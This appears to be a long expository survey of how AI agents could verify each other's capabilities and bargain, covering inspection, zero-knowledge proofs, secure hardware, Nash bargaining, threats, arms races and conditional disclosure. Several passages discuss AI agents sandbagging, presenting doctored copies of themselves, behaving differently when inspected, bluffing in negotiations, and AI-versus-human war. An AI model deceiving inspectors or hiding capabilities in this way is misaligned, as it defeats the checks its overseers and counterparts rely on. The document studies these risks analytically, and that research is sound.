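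PaulK says such logs could show that A is running the agreed program, but not that A is running nothing else. To rule out other programs, B has to know how much computing power A has. Suppose A's hardware can do 100 units of work a second and the agreed program needs 70. B could make A use the other 30 on puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check, leaving nothing for secret work. A could defeat this by finding a faster way to solve the puzzles, or by owning hardware that B doesn't know about. Having no spare capacity would also make A vulnerable. PaulK accepts these objections and can imagine the scheme working only for short periods or between very unequal parties.

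The contributors disagree more deeply about whether an agent can inspect another that is equally capable. Max H compares inspection to airport security, whose designers needn't be cleverer than every smuggler as long as smuggling is hard enough that most travellers prefer to go through honestly. Another contributor replies that airport screeners know roughly what to look for, whereas missing one trick by a hostile AI could be fatal. On this view, B could be sure of A only by simulating all of it, which would take far more computing power than A has. Max H's argument seems stronger when the agents would gain from a deal and can design themselves to be easy to inspect, and weaker when one of them would gain a lot from a single successful deception.

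Interpretability research tries to work out what a model's internal activity means, so that the model can be inspected without a full simulation. In the sandbagging experiment, the second team used probes, which are simple programs trained to recognise signs of deception in that activity. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagger, but they also flagged honest models that the first team had given odd habits, such as using double negatives. The second team had full access to the models' weights, and the models were much smaller than today's best, so B would be unwise to rely on such tools against a capable agent that had prepared for them.

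Full inspection also puts A at a serious disadvantage. B would see A's weaknesses, and if B kept the weights, it could run them and gain many of A's capabilities.

### Proofs and secure hardware

Cryptography can be used to prove facts about a program without revealing the program. A can first publish a hash of its weights, which commits it to that model. It then answers B's test questions and supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which lets B verify that the committed model produced those answers but reveals nothing else about the model. B then knows that no hidden person or larger model supplied the answers. However, the model may still have underperformed, and A may have a better one that it didn't commit to.

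Formal verification could prove how a program behaves on every input, not only the ones B tried. The forum post *Proof of Collusion* suggests that formal verification of neural networks, combined with cryptographic proofs, might let future AIs cooperate very widely, and adds that this might be very bad.

Two agents can also use secure multi-party computation, in which they jointly calculate a result from secret inputs and each learns only the result. A and B could use it to find out whether any split would satisfy both of them, without revealing the minimum each would accept. But the calculation does not stop A from entering a false minimum, which could make the result wrong.

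A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. It can also prove to someone elsewhere exactly which code it is running, a process called remote attestation. *Conditional Recall* cites measurements in which this protection slowed Nvidia's Hopper chips by no more than 7%, so running language models inside a trusted execution environment is practical. However, researchers have broken this isolation with side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as the timing of memory access.

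Attestation identifies A's code but doesn't measure what the code can do, so B would still need to test it. The sealed environment allows a better test. A could load its model, B could load questions that A has never seen, and the hardware could release only the score.

### Inspectors that forget

Some AI safety researchers have proposed that each agent give the other a copy of itself to question until the questioner is satisfied. In a more cautious version, one agent sends a copy of itself into a sealed environment to examine the other there. The copy reports only the information needed for the bargain, and the environment then deletes the copy.

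*Conditional Recall*, which studies agents that can commit to forgetting, applies this idea to war. Each country sends a general to the other's base to see all of its weapons. The generals negotiate based on what they saw and then forget it, so neither side can use the other's secrets to attack. Instances of a language model could do the same, since each could hold private information, check the others' reasoning for leaks and then disappear.

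The amount of information leaked depends on what the inspector may report. If it can name only a whole-number share from 0 to 100, its message carries less than seven bits, far too little to describe a secret weapon. But if B's inspector recommends that B accept 20 instead of 40, B still learns that A is much stronger than B thought, and may start looking for the reason. Repeated inspections would leak more.

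The proposal also has the same problems as inspection. A might present a weakened or doctored copy, or keep stronger ones elsewhere. A copy that realises it is under inspection could behave differently. Even an honest exchange has risks. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites research on agents that can use resources to simulate each other. Simulation can lead to cooperation where distrust is the only obstacle, but it can also leave the agents worse off by making new threats possible. For instance, an agent with a private copy of its rival could try threats on the copy until it found one that worked.

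Another example in *Conditional Recall* shows that forgetting can benefit the agent that forgets. A shop sells a product to the same customer on two consecutive days. The customer values it equally on both days, at an amount equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If the shop remembers the first day, a customer who values the product highly may refuse to buy that day to avoid a higher price on the second. The shop then earns an average of 0.45 over the two days. If it can commit to forgetting, it charges 0.5 each day and earns an average of 0.5 over the two days. An agent that expects to meet another one repeatedly might likewise learn more by proving that it will forget.

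Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, describe how AI agents could help an inventor sell an idea. An inventor can't sell an idea without describing it, but a buyer who has heard the description no longer needs to pay. Suppose the idea is worth 100 with the buyer's investment and 40 to the inventor alone. Without protection, the inventor reveals nothing and gets 40. In the proposed scheme, each side sends an AI agent into secure hardware, where the inventor's agent reveals everything. If the agents agree, the hardware releases the idea and the payment together. If they don't, it deletes the conversation. The agents split the gain of 60 equally, so the inventor ends up with 70 and the buyer with 30. Real agents make mistakes, but Stephenson and colleagues find that most of the benefit remains if the buyer's agent has a spending limit and the inventor's agent can refuse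 a deal.

The hardware can protect a secret only up to a certain value, because its operators could break in and steal it. Stephenson and colleagues therefore divide the secret among several operators, so that a minimum number must collude to read it. Suppose each break-in has a 50% chance of detection, and every colluder pays $10 million if anyone notices. A single operator has no reason to steal a secret worth up to $10 million. If three have to collude, the chance that nobody notices falls to one in eight and each gets only a third of the proceeds, so the limit rises to $210 million. That would cover many commercial secrets, but not a secret that decides which of two powerful AIs prevails. The winner might also be too strong for anyone to fine.

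Today's language models don't make good use of such protection. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, had ten models answer a buyer's questions about an invention, in 2,000 runs, and scored how much they gave away from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The average was 0.30 when the prompt said there was no secure hardware and 0.45 when it said there was. When the model could also run a check, the average was 0.47 if the check passed and 0.09 if it failed. All ten models disclosed less after a failed check. After a passed check, seven disclosed more and three disclosed less, including GPT-4o, which cut its disclosure by about 70%.

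An unsupported claim therefore changed the models' behaviour more, on average, than the evidence meant to support it. None of the runs used secure hardware, so the models that stayed guarded were right to do so, although they could not have known this. In an earlier trial with the board game Diplomacy, models that could negotiate under this kind of protection formed fewer and weaker alliances than models that couldn't.

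### How poor measurement can lead to war

Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that the difficulty of measuring AI capabilities makes war between AIs and people more likely, because the two sides may disagree so much about who would win that they can't reach a deal.

In the example of the resource worth 100, where fighting costs each agent 10, a deal is possible only if A's estimate of its own chance of winning exceeds B's estimate of A's chance by less than 20 percentage points. Suppose A puts its chance at 0.65 and B puts A's chance at 0.5. A expects to get 55 from fighting and B expects to get 40, so both would prefer a deal that gives A between 55 and 60. Rough measurements may therefore be good enough when the costs of fighting are high. If fighting cost each agent only 1, the gap between the estimates would have to be less than two points. Conflicts with low fighting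 costs, perhaps those fought over networks, would therefore need much better measurement.

Goldstein gives seven reasons to expect poor measurement of capabilities, and five would apply just as well between two AIs. Nobody knows how to turn a benchmark score into a chance of victory. AI systems are hard to interpret, and they behave unpredictably in situations unlike their training. The fighting might be over information and networks instead of territory, and there is no record of earlier wars to learn from. The other two reasons are that people and machines have different physical weaknesses and make decisions at very different speeds. These differences matter less when both sides are machines.

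Goldstein also considers the objection that two sides can find a contest hard to predict and still agree on the odds. Goldstein replies that people and AIs may analyse evidence differently, that people are likely to be overconfident, and that bluffing works better when neither side knows much. Two agents built on the same model might well analyse evidence alike, which would avoid the first problem, but they would still have reason to bluff.

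Even an accurate measurement of an agent's capabilities goes out of date. Goldstein expects AI capabilities to grow with computing power and data, sometimes in sudden jumps, and perhaps faster once AIs improve themselves. An agent can also gain abilities quickly by acquiring new tools or running more copies of itself. The Internet-Drafts address changes that arise in ordinary business. Somoza encourages short expiry times for evidence about an agent's software, such as the 12 hours in the draft's example. Feng would require agents to report a lost capability and to renegotiate before using a new one. These rules cover only the capabilities agents choose to declare.

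Goldstein proposes capping increases in AI capabilities, mainly to prevent sudden shifts in power. A cap on two agents would also keep their measurements of each other's capabilities valid for longer, but each agent would need a way to check that the other was keeping to it.

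## Power: how strength affects the terms of a deal

An agent's power is how far it can secure the outcome it wants, or harm the other agent, if they reach no deal. Power depends partly on the opponent, so B can't judge the strength of A's bargaining position from A's capabilities alone. For example, if A can break into any server that runs a certain operating system, it has a lot of power over a rival that keeps everything on such servers, but that skill gives it no power over a rival that doesn't use them.

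Power also depends on how much each agent cares about the stakes. In the earlier example, A would win a fight over a resource worth 100 with probability 0.6, and each agent would lose 10 by fighting. Suppose the resource mattered only a quarter as much to A, while the damage from a fight stayed the same. On a scale where the resource is still worth 100 to A, that damage is now 40, so A can expect only 20 from a fight instead of 50. A's weapons and odds of winning haven't changed, but it would now accept a much worse deal.

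### The disagreement point and the Nash solution

*Information Bargaining* (2025) defines a bargaining game as a set of possible agreements and a disagreement point, which is what each agent gets if they don't agree. At least one agreement must be better for both agents than the disagreement point. The disagreement point matters because either agent can bring it about alone by refusing a deal. In the example, it is 50 for A and 30 for B, which limits A's share to between 50 and 70 but doesn't determine which deal in that range they make.

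In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to pick one deal. The Nash solution is the deal that maximises the product of the two agents' gains over the disagreement point. If A gets 55, it gains 5 and B gains 15, so the product is 75. If A gets 65, the product is again 75. At 60 each agent gains 10 and the product is 100, its maximum, so A gets 60 and B gets 40.

Nash derived the product from four conditions that a reasonable rule should meet, and *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2025) recounts that no other rule meets them all. No other deal should make one agent better off than the chosen deal does without making the other worse off. The choice should also stay the same if we swap which agent we call A, remove deals that the agents would not have chosen anyway, or change the units in which an agent measures its utility. The last condition is useful for strangers, whose utility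 numbers have no common unit. If A tripled all its numbers, every product would triple and 60 would still be the best choice.

In this example, A's share is its percentage chance of winning plus half the amount by which B's losses from a fight would exceed A's. The version of A that cares less about the resource gets 60 + (10 − 40)/2, or 45.

Real agents haggle instead of maximising products, but haggling can produce nearly the same split. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes a model in which two agents take turns proposing a split, and every rejection shrinks the amount they have to divide. Suppose they are dividing the 20 that a fight would destroy, and each rejection shrinks the amount by 10%. The first to propose gets 10.5 and the other gets 9.5. If each rejection shrinks it by only 1%, the first gets 10.05. The split approaches Nash's equal division as the agents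 become more patient.

Unequal patience has a much larger effect. If each rejection reduces the deal's value by 10% for B and only 1% for A, A gets about 92% of the surplus when it proposes first. An agent that has to finish a job by Friday is therefore in a weak position against one that can wait, even if the two would do equally well in a fight.

### Why threats pay

Now suppose A acquires a weapon that raises B's cost of fighting from 10 to 30 and changes nothing else, including A's chance of winning. B can then expect only 10 from a fight, so the Nash solution gives A 70 instead of 60, even though A never uses the weapon.

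*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to cover threats like this. In this version, which *Equilibrium and Infeasibility* (2026) also analyses, each player first chooses a threat, then demands a payoff once both threats are known. If both demands can be met, the players get what they asked for. Otherwise, they carry out their threats.

Many pairs of demands are equilibria of the second stage, but only the Nash solution remains an equilibrium if the players are always slightly unsure which demands will fit. An agent that asks for a little more gains a little if the demands still fit, but risks losing its whole gain from the deal. The agent that stands to gain more is therefore more cautious. In the example, the two are equally cautious at 60.

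The forum post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* shows that in a family of bargaining solutions that includes Nash's, each side's payoff comes from a contest in which it tries to maximise its own utility minus the other's. A threat can therefore benefit an agent even if carrying it out would hurt that agent. If A's weapon would make a fight worse by 10 for A and 30 for B, so that A could expect 40 from a fight and B nothing, A would still get 70 from a deal. Even an agent with no spite therefore has reason to prepare to act spitefully if talks fail, provided the other agent believes it would follow through.

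### Bargaining or extortion?

It's hard to say whether A's extra 10 comes from tough bargaining or extortion. The Nash solution depends only on the possible deals and the disagreement point, which are the same whether A built the weapon to frighten B or already had it for protection against someone else.

One test for extortion is whether B would be better off if everyone knew that it never gave in. If A knew that the weapon would win no concessions, A would have no reason to build it, and B would get 40 instead of 30. By this test the extra 10 is extortion. But the original 60–40 deal counts as trade, because if A knew that B would never accept any split, A would fight and B would get 30 instead of 40.

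This second result gives A 60, which most people would call robbery if B had owned the whole resource before A arrived. But a reputation for refusing wouldn't protect B, because A expects 50 from attacking and nothing from leaving B alone.

The answer depends on the default, which is what would have happened if nobody had made a demand. Negotiators try to shift this default. In one example from *extortion and trade negotiations*, a negotiator asks for a concession to help contain their crazy president, without threatening anyone. In another, one person has water, the other has food, and both will die if they don't trade. Death is the disagreement point, but neither would choose it, so it's unclear whether it can serve as the default.

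Clifton counts extortion itself as a failure of cooperation because carrying out a threat usually harms both sides, as war does. An agent will lose good trades if it refuses everything that resembles a threat, but giving in every time will attract more threats. It therefore needs a way to decide which demands to refuse, and bargaining theory has no agreed method for this.

### Can agents skip the arms race?

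If strength improves the terms of a deal, both agents have a reason to arm before they talk. Suppose either can build a weapon that raises the other's cost of fighting from 10 to 30, and that building it costs 4. If they then divide the resource by the Nash solution, they end up with these payoffs:

| | B doesn't build | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A doesn't build | A 60, B 40 | A 50, B 46 |
| A builds | A 66, B 30 | A 56, B 36 |

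Each agent does better by building, whatever the other does. When both build, they still divide the resource 60–40, but each has wasted 4. A fight would also be worse, leaving A with 30 and B with 10. But any deal that gives A between 30 and 90 is now better for both than fighting, so the agents can disagree more about who would win and still find a deal.

In a forum debate about a first meeting between two superintelligences, one participant expected a race. A benevolent AI would suspect that the other wanted only paperclips and might switch it off, so it would visibly use resources to protect its power supply, and the other would respond. A second participant replied that sufficiently rational agents would skip the race. They would predict how much each would lose in the race and any war, and bargain over the predicted result without building anything. If the paperclip maximiser could destroy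 half of what the other valued, they would agree on a future with more paperclips, perhaps by merging into one AI that weighs both goals.

The first participant objected that such a deal rewards an agent for being hard to defeat. The paperclip maximiser would have a reason to build weapons and defences first, or to pretend that it was stronger than it was. A weaker side might also drag out the talks while it armed itself, or display fake missiles. The second participant conceded that the bargaining would probably involve many kinds of deception and that we know almost nothing about it, but expected the AIs to find a way to reach a deal because both would gain.

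The table supports the second participant as long as both agents know what each could build. They can predict that a race would leave them with 56 and 36, so they can skip it, share the 8 they save, and get 60 and 40. But suppose A says that it could build the weapon and B could not. If B believes this, B will expect a race to leave A with 66 and B with 30, and an agreement to skip it and share the 4 saved would give A 68 instead of 60. A gains 8 if B believes the claim and loses nothing by making it, so B has no reason to believe it. A could prove the claim by building the weapon, and would give up only 4 to do so. The agents can skip the race only if they have some other way to prove what they could have built, preferably one that doesn't show the other side how to counter it.

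### When the same facts lead to different odds

To bargain over the predicted result of a war, the agents also have to agree on the prediction. Fearon argues that rational agents with the same evidence will agree, but his argument assumes that they start from the same prior, the probabilities an agent assigns before seeing the evidence.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* points out that many priors are reasonable and that rationality doesn't require any particular one. A machine-learning system's prior might depend on its random initial weights or on which opponents it met in training. One agent might then make a threat it considers believable while another agent, with a different prior, takes it for a bluff.

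Suppose A and B both know that A has won three of four test battles. They can still disagree about A's chance of winning without either making a mistake. A started out thinking that every probability of winning was equally likely, so it now puts its chance at 66.7%. B started out fairly sure that they were evenly matched, as if it had already seen 20 battles and each side had won ten, so it now puts A's chance at 54.2%.

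If fighting reduces each agent's payoff by 10, A expects 56.7 from a fight and B expects 35.8, so both would prefer any deal that gives A between 56.7 and 64.2. But suppose each proposes the Nash solution based on its own estimate. A proposes 66.7 for itself, which would leave B with 33.3, less than B expects from fighting. B proposes 54.2 for A, less than A expects from fighting. Each would therefore rather fight than accept the other's proposal, even though they have the same evidence and the same standard of fairness.

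Clifton's 2020 agenda describes a result by the political scientists Fey and Ramsay, who assume that the two sides share a prior and agree on how their strengths determine the odds of winning. Each side knows its own strength but not the other's. A peaceful settlement has to satisfy the strongest possible version of each side, so one exists only if war is costly enough. If the strongest possible A would expect to win 70% of the time and the strongest possible B 50%, the two sides' costs of fighting over a resource worth 100 must total at least 20. Clifton notes that it isn't clear how the sides would bargain if they didn't share these assumptions. They could ask a trusted third party to estimate the odds, but they would have to agree on the third party. Bargaining over the odds directly could lead to an endless series of further bargaining problems.

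*Collaborative game specification* (Clifton, 2021) proposes that the agents first agree on a common model of their situation, then use it to reach a deal. The paper illustrates this with a version of Chicken in which each driver estimates the payoffs with some random error, as two AI systems might even if they learned from the same data. Each driver then follows whichever equilibrium seems to have the higher total payoff. Half the time a driver's errors lead it to drive straight on, so the two crash a quarter of the time. Under Clifton's procedure, the drivers instead share their estimates, average them and play the best equilibrium of the averaged game.

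In the test-battle example, the average of 66.7% and 54.2% is 60.4%. The Nash solution then gives A 60.4, which both agents prefer to fighting. But averaging rewards exaggeration. If A reported 70% instead of 66.7%, it would get 62.1.

Clifton's remedy is for each agent to refuse to combine models when the other's report is too far from its own. If the agents in the example set the limit at 15 percentage points, A's report of 70% would be too high, while the honest reports would pass. The limit would also prevent two honest agents from combining models if their estimates were 16 points apart. Clifton accepts that some attempts will fail for this reason when neither agent can check the other's model.

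A shared model can also be wrong. In Clifton's example, two agents underestimate how often a warning system will falsely report a nuclear launch, so they put their weapons on sensitive triggers. Even with a shared model, the agents still need a rule for choosing among the deals it allows.

### When standards of fairness clash

Agents that agree on every fact may still disagree about what is fair. In the 60–40 example, several well-known rules give the same answer, but their answers can differ when one agent is more risk-averse than the other.

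Suppose A and B are dividing a pie and get nothing if they can't agree. A is risk-neutral, so it values a share x at x. B is risk-averse and values its share, 1 − x, at √(1 − x). *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* uses this example to compare bargaining solutions.

| Rule | How it chooses | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Largest product of gains | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Each agent gains the same fraction of the most it could gain | 0.618 | 0.382 |
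| Egalitarian | Largest gain for whichever agent gains less | 0.618 | 0.382 |
| Utilitarian | Largest sum of utilities | 0.750 | 0.250 |

The Nash solution maximizes x√(1 − x), which gives x = 2/3. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution sets x equal to √(1 − x), because the most either agent could get is the whole pie, which is worth 1 to each. The utilitarian solution maximizes x + √(1 − x), which gives x = 3/4, the point at which a little more pie would be worth the same to both agents.

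If A insists on its Nash share and B on its Kalai-Smorodinsky share, their demands add up to 1.049 times the pie. If neither can back down, both get nothing because of a dispute over less than 5% of it.

The agents can't easily settle this by working out which rule is correct, because each has drawbacks. Under the Nash solution, an agent can end up worse off when the possible payoffs improve. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution can change when the agents rule out a deal that neither would have chosen. The other two rules require comparing A's units of utility with B's, and the agents may have no agreed way to do that.

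*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) tested what happens when separately trained agents meet. In one game, two players choose between two concerts, Bach and Stravinsky, and get nothing unless they choose the same one. Bach gives 4 to the first player and 1 to the second, while Stravinsky gives 2 to each. Three reasonable standards recommend different ways to play. Bach has the higher total, Stravinsky is more equal, and the Nash solution is to let a fair coin decide, which gives the players averages of 3 and 1.5.

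In games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In the concert game and a more complex coin-collecting game, they did somewhat worse than agents trained together even when both followed the same standard of fairness, and much worse when they followed different ones. In the coin game, some agents mistook the other's standard for cheating and punished it.

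Stastny and colleagues then gave agents a set of acceptable standards instead of one. When an agent noticed that its partner was following a different standard, it picked again at random from its own set. It punished only real cheating. In the concert game, coordination failed only if the two sets had no standard in common.

A partner can exploit this flexibility. If an agent accepts either the utilitarian standard or a more equal one, it will end up with the equal one whenever its partner accepts only that. An agent therefore does better by looking inflexible, but two inflexible agents may get nothing. The experiments also assumed that each agent knew the other's payoffs, which strangers would first have to learn.

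Shared standards at least rule out some demands. Stastny and colleagues compare an outcome that gives two players payoffs of 15 and 10 with one that gives them 1 and 11. The second player prefers the second outcome, but it is not the better one under any impartial standard, meaning one that ignores which player is which.

People from different cultures also bargain by different standards. In ultimatum game experiments cited by the Center on Long-Term Risk, average offers usually ranged from 42% to 48% among Western university students, but from 25% to 57% across 15 small-scale societies.

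Greater intelligence may not help AI systems avoid such clashes, because any method of choosing between the standards will favour one side, and the agents would have to bargain over the method too. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore thinks developers may be better placed to agree on compatible standards than the systems they build. Developers know less about which standard would favour them, so they have less to argue over.

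### Accepting an unfair offer some of the time

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) looked for a way for agents to cooperate without first agreeing on what is fair. Two agents that can read each other's code play four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They get 8 points each if they never cooperate and 12 each if they always do. Suppose the first agent offers to cooperate in only three rounds if the second cooperates in all four. The first would then get 14 and the second 9. The second would do better to accept than to get 8, but if other agents knew it would accept, none would offer it more.

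Yudkowsky suggests that an agent accept a deal it considers unfair only if the other side also does worse than it would under the deal the agent considers fair. An agent that considers 12 each fair could accept 10 for itself and 11 for the other. The other agent then gains nothing by claiming a different idea of fairness, and both still get more than 8.

In a comment, Stuart Armstrong proposed giving each agent what the other considers its fair share. In the pie example, A would get 0.618 and B 0.333, and they would lose only the remaining 0.049. Another commenter objected that under this rule an agent loses nothing by reducing the other's share, so a slightly spiteful agent would do it. Under Yudkowsky's version, an agent always loses something by claiming more than the other considers fair.

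The forum post *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* describes a later version, taken from Yudkowsky's fiction, that uses probabilities. Suppose one player offers to split $10 and keep $6, and the other considers $5 each fair. The second player accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the first can expect slightly less than $5 and would have done better to offer an equal split. Even an offer of only $1 is accepted with a probability of almost 5/9. In the pie example, B would accept A's demand for 0.667 about 92.7% of the time, so both would end up with nothing only about 7% of the time, instead of every time.

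The post applies the same method to threats. In its version of Chicken, the fair outcome is worth 2 to each driver, a driver that refuses to swerve gets 5 if the other swerves, and a crash is worth -100. If one driver refuses to swerve, the other should swerve 97% of the time. The one that refuses then averages 1.85, less than the 2 it would get from the fair outcome.

The method causes more fighting when the aggressor has less to lose from a fight. In the original example, suppose A demands 65 and B considers 60 fair. A can expect 50 even if B refuses, so B must refuse at least a third of the time to make the demand unprofitable. If A demands 70, B must refuse at least half the time.

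One objection in the post's comments is that a first player who can make a second offer can ask for $9, which the other accepts about half the time, and offer an equal split if refused, for an average of about $7. A commenter sympathetic to the Center on Long-Term Risk's work argues that just as the target wants to be known for a policy that doesn't change in response to threats, the threatener wants to be known for making threats whatever the target's policy is. This symmetry casts some doubt on the post's prediction that capable agents will settle on not threatening each other.

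B also has to know what A would gain, and the post recommends never giving in when payoffs are unknown. A could try to mislead B instead. If A convinced B that A could expect 55 from a fight, B would consider 62.5 a fair share for A and would accept a demand for 65 almost three-quarters of the time. A would then average about 61, more than the 60 it could have had by asking for its actual fair share.

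## Disclosure: when an agent gains by revealing what it knows

If B would do well in a fight, it wants A to know this, because A will then offer it more. B would want A to believe this even if it were false, so a strong B needs evidence that a weak B could not produce. It also needs to show that evidence without helping A attack it.

### What talk alone can achieve

Cheap talk can't convince A that B is strong, because a weak B would say the same thing. A can always ignore such talk, and if A does, B has no reason to make it informative. Every game with cheap talk therefore has a "babbling equilibrium", as Wolitzky explains in *Lecture 4* (2024) of an MIT game theory course. If the speaker wants the same response whatever the truth is, as B does when it asks for a larger share, every equilibrium is of this kind.

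Talk can be informative when the agents' interests partly align. Suppose A and B are negotiating over two computing clusters that are equally useful to A, but B's software runs on only one of them. B has no reason to lie about which one it wants, so A can believe what B says. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) rejects both the view that cheap talk is never credible and the view that it generally leads to efficient outcomes.

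Talk can also help agents settle on one of several possible deals. Suppose there are two deals, each worth 3 to the agent it favours and 1 to the other, and both agents get nothing unless they settle on the same one. Without talking, the only equilibrium that treats the agents alike has each insist on its favourite deal 75% of the time, and they reach a deal only 37.5% of the time. If each first announces "insist" or "yield", and both follow the announcements whenever these are compatible, each will announce "insist" 90% of the time and they will reach a deal about 49% of the time. Farrell (1987) shows in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* that such talk can't produce complete coordination if the agents' interests conflict even slightly.

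### When silence means weakness

Verifiable disclosure means revealing private information in a form the other agent can check and the discloser can't fake. If B can do this, A may be able to learn B's strength even when B says nothing. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published this argument in 1981, and game theorists now call the process unraveling.

Suppose A and B contest a resource worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. Only B knows B's chance of winning, which is equally likely to be 40%, 50% or 60%. A gives B a share equal to A's best estimate of that chance.

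If B never disclosed anything, A would estimate B's chance at 50% and give it 50. But if B's chance is 60%, it can prove this and get 60. A then knows that a silent B has a chance of 40% or 50%, so it gives a silent B only 45. Now B also gains by disclosing a chance of 50%. A silent B must therefore have a chance of 40%, so A gives it 40. A learns B's strength in every case, even though B is free to conceal it.

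Unraveling can stop early if A isn't sure that B can prove its strength. In the example, suppose half of all agents in B's position can't prove their strength. A can't tell whether a silent B is weak or strong but unable to prove it, so A gives a silent B 47.5. If B's chance is 40%, it gains 7.5 by staying silent. If B's chance is 60% and it has no proof, it expects 50 from fighting, so it fights.

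There can be a similar effect when B loses something by proving its strength. If it loses 6, B will still prove a chance of 60%. But if its chance is 50%, B will stay silent, because silence gets it 45 and proof would leave it with 44.

*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) combines the two obstacles in one model, where outsiders can't observe an agent's cost of disclosure and an agent without proof has an infinite cost. It shows that a positive cost does not always prevent full disclosure, contrary to a common belief among economists. Full disclosure is more likely to survive if very bad news is possible. In the example, suppose B's lowest possible chance of winning is 10% instead of 40%. If its chance might be either 10% or 50%, a silent B would get only 30, so a B with a 50% chance would rather pay 6 to disclose and keep 44.

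Bertomeu and colleagues also find that, under mild conditions, an equilibrium with some concealment exists even when full disclosure is also an equilibrium. In their data on companies' earnings forecasts, managers disclose a lot of bad news. Models in which every company has the same known disclosure cost can't explain this, but it makes sense if costs differ and outsiders can't see them. A would therefore need to know a lot about B's situation before treating B's silence as proof of weakness.

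### When proof exposes a weak point

B may have good reason to withhold proof, even if the proof takes no effort to produce and A knows that B has it. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) gives an example adapted from a model of war by political scientists Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar. B can prove its strength only by admitting inspectors, who will also find out where B is vulnerable.

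Suppose B is either strong, with a 70% chance of winning a fight, or weak, with a 30% chance of winning. A thinks there is a 60% chance that B is strong. The resource is again worth 100, a fight costs each agent 10, and A can make a single offer. A strong B will accept 60 or more, and a weak B 20 or more. If A offers 60, it keeps 40 for certain. If A offers 20, it keeps 80 when B is weak and gets an average of 20 from a fight when B is strong, for an overall average of 44. A therefore offers 20, and they fight if B is strong.

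In general, A makes the low offer if the probability that B is strong is below (pS − pW)/(pS − pW + cA + cB). pS and pW are the chances of winning for a strong and a weak B, and cA and cB are the costs of fighting for A and B, as fractions of the prize. With these numbers the threshold is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.667, so A still makes the low offer when the chance that B is strong is 60%.

B also has a weak point in one of two places. If A makes a sneak attack on the right place, A gains 5 and B loses 15. If A attacks the wrong place, A loses 8. A considers both places equally likely, so it would lose 1.5 on average by attacking, and leaves B alone.

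A strong B that admits the inspectors gets an offer of 60 instead of 20, but A also learns where to attack, and B ends up with 45. B would get 60 by keeping the inspectors out and fighting. Because a strong B refuses inspection, A can't infer from a refusal that B is weak, and unraveling never starts.

Without the weak point, a strong B could safely prove its strength, and A would offer 60 to avoid the fight. But B already expected 60 from fighting, so A would keep the whole benefit of avoiding it. A strong B gains from disclosure only if it can also get more than 60.

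### Making disclosure conditional

Conditional disclosure is verifiable disclosure that an agent makes only if the other agent is already bound to use the information in an agreed way. In the example, B admits the inspectors only if A has bound itself to divide the resource according to the odds that the inspectors find and not to attack the weak point.

| | B discloses nothing | B discloses unconditionally | B discloses conditionally |
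|---|---|---|---|
| Strong B gets | 60, by fighting | 45 | 70 |
| Weak B gets | 20 | 5 | 30 |
| A gets on average | 44 | 61 | 46 |

Both kinds of B gain 10 compared with disclosing nothing, and A gains 2 on average. A would most like B to disclose unconditionally, but B won't.

A benefits from this split because a strong B is fairly likely. If the chance of a strong B were only 40%, A would average 56 from the low offer and only 54 from the conditional deal, so it would refuse the deal. The agents could still agree to give a strong B 65 and a weak B 25. A would then average 59, and both kinds of B would still do better than without disclosure.

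### The folk theorem for conditional disclosure

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a general result of this kind, a folk theorem for games with any number of players, each with private information called its type. A folk theorem in game theory shows that a wide range of outcomes can be equilibria, usually because the players can punish anyone who departs from the plan.

In their model, each agent learns its type and then submits a commitment device, which will make its decisions. All the agents submit their devices at the same time, and each device can identify the others. A device contains two rules:

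- The disclosure rule reveals the agent's type only to agents that submitted the agreed device.
- The action rule plays the agent's part of the agreed plan if every agent submitted the agreed device. If one agent did not, the rule makes the others punish it.

The rules check which device an agent submitted, not what that device will output. Otherwise, A's device might need B's output before it could produce its own, while B's device needed A's.

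Under the theorem, the agents can achieve any feasible outcome in equilibrium as long as it is interim individually rational. "Interim" refers to the stage at which an agent knows its own type but not the others'. An outcome is interim individually rational if every type of every agent expects at least as much from the outcome as it could secure if all the other agents did their worst to punish it. DiGiovanni and Clifton also prove the converse, that no equilibrium gives any type less than this.

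In the example, the worst A can do to B is offer it nothing and attack one of the two possible weak points at random. A strong B would fight and expect 60, minus an average loss of 7.5 from the sneak attack, so its minimum is 52.5. A weak B's minimum is 12.5. The worst B can do to A is fight whatever A offers, which leaves A with 36 on average. The conditional deal gives a strong B 70, a weak B 30 and A 46, all well above these minimums.

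The punishment has to work even if the punished agent has not revealed its private information. It may also depend on the punished agent not knowing the others' types. With three or more agents, the punishers therefore share their information with each other but not with the agent they punish.

Earlier work by the economist Françoise Forges, on commitment devices that could not prove an agent's type, also required outcomes to be incentive compatible, meaning that no type would gain by claiming to be another. The conditional deal does not meet this requirement, because a weak B would get 70 instead of 30 by successfully claiming to be strong. Without proof, any deal that always kept the peace would have to give both types of B the same share, since B would otherwise claim to be whichever type got more.

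When agents can prove their types, a weak B can't pass as strong. If it refuses to submit the agreed device, A will punish it. DiGiovanni and Clifton can therefore drop the requirement of incentive compatibility, which can make a large difference. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed that when a buyer and a seller each privately know what an item is worth to them, incentive compatibility can rule out every fully efficient way of trading.

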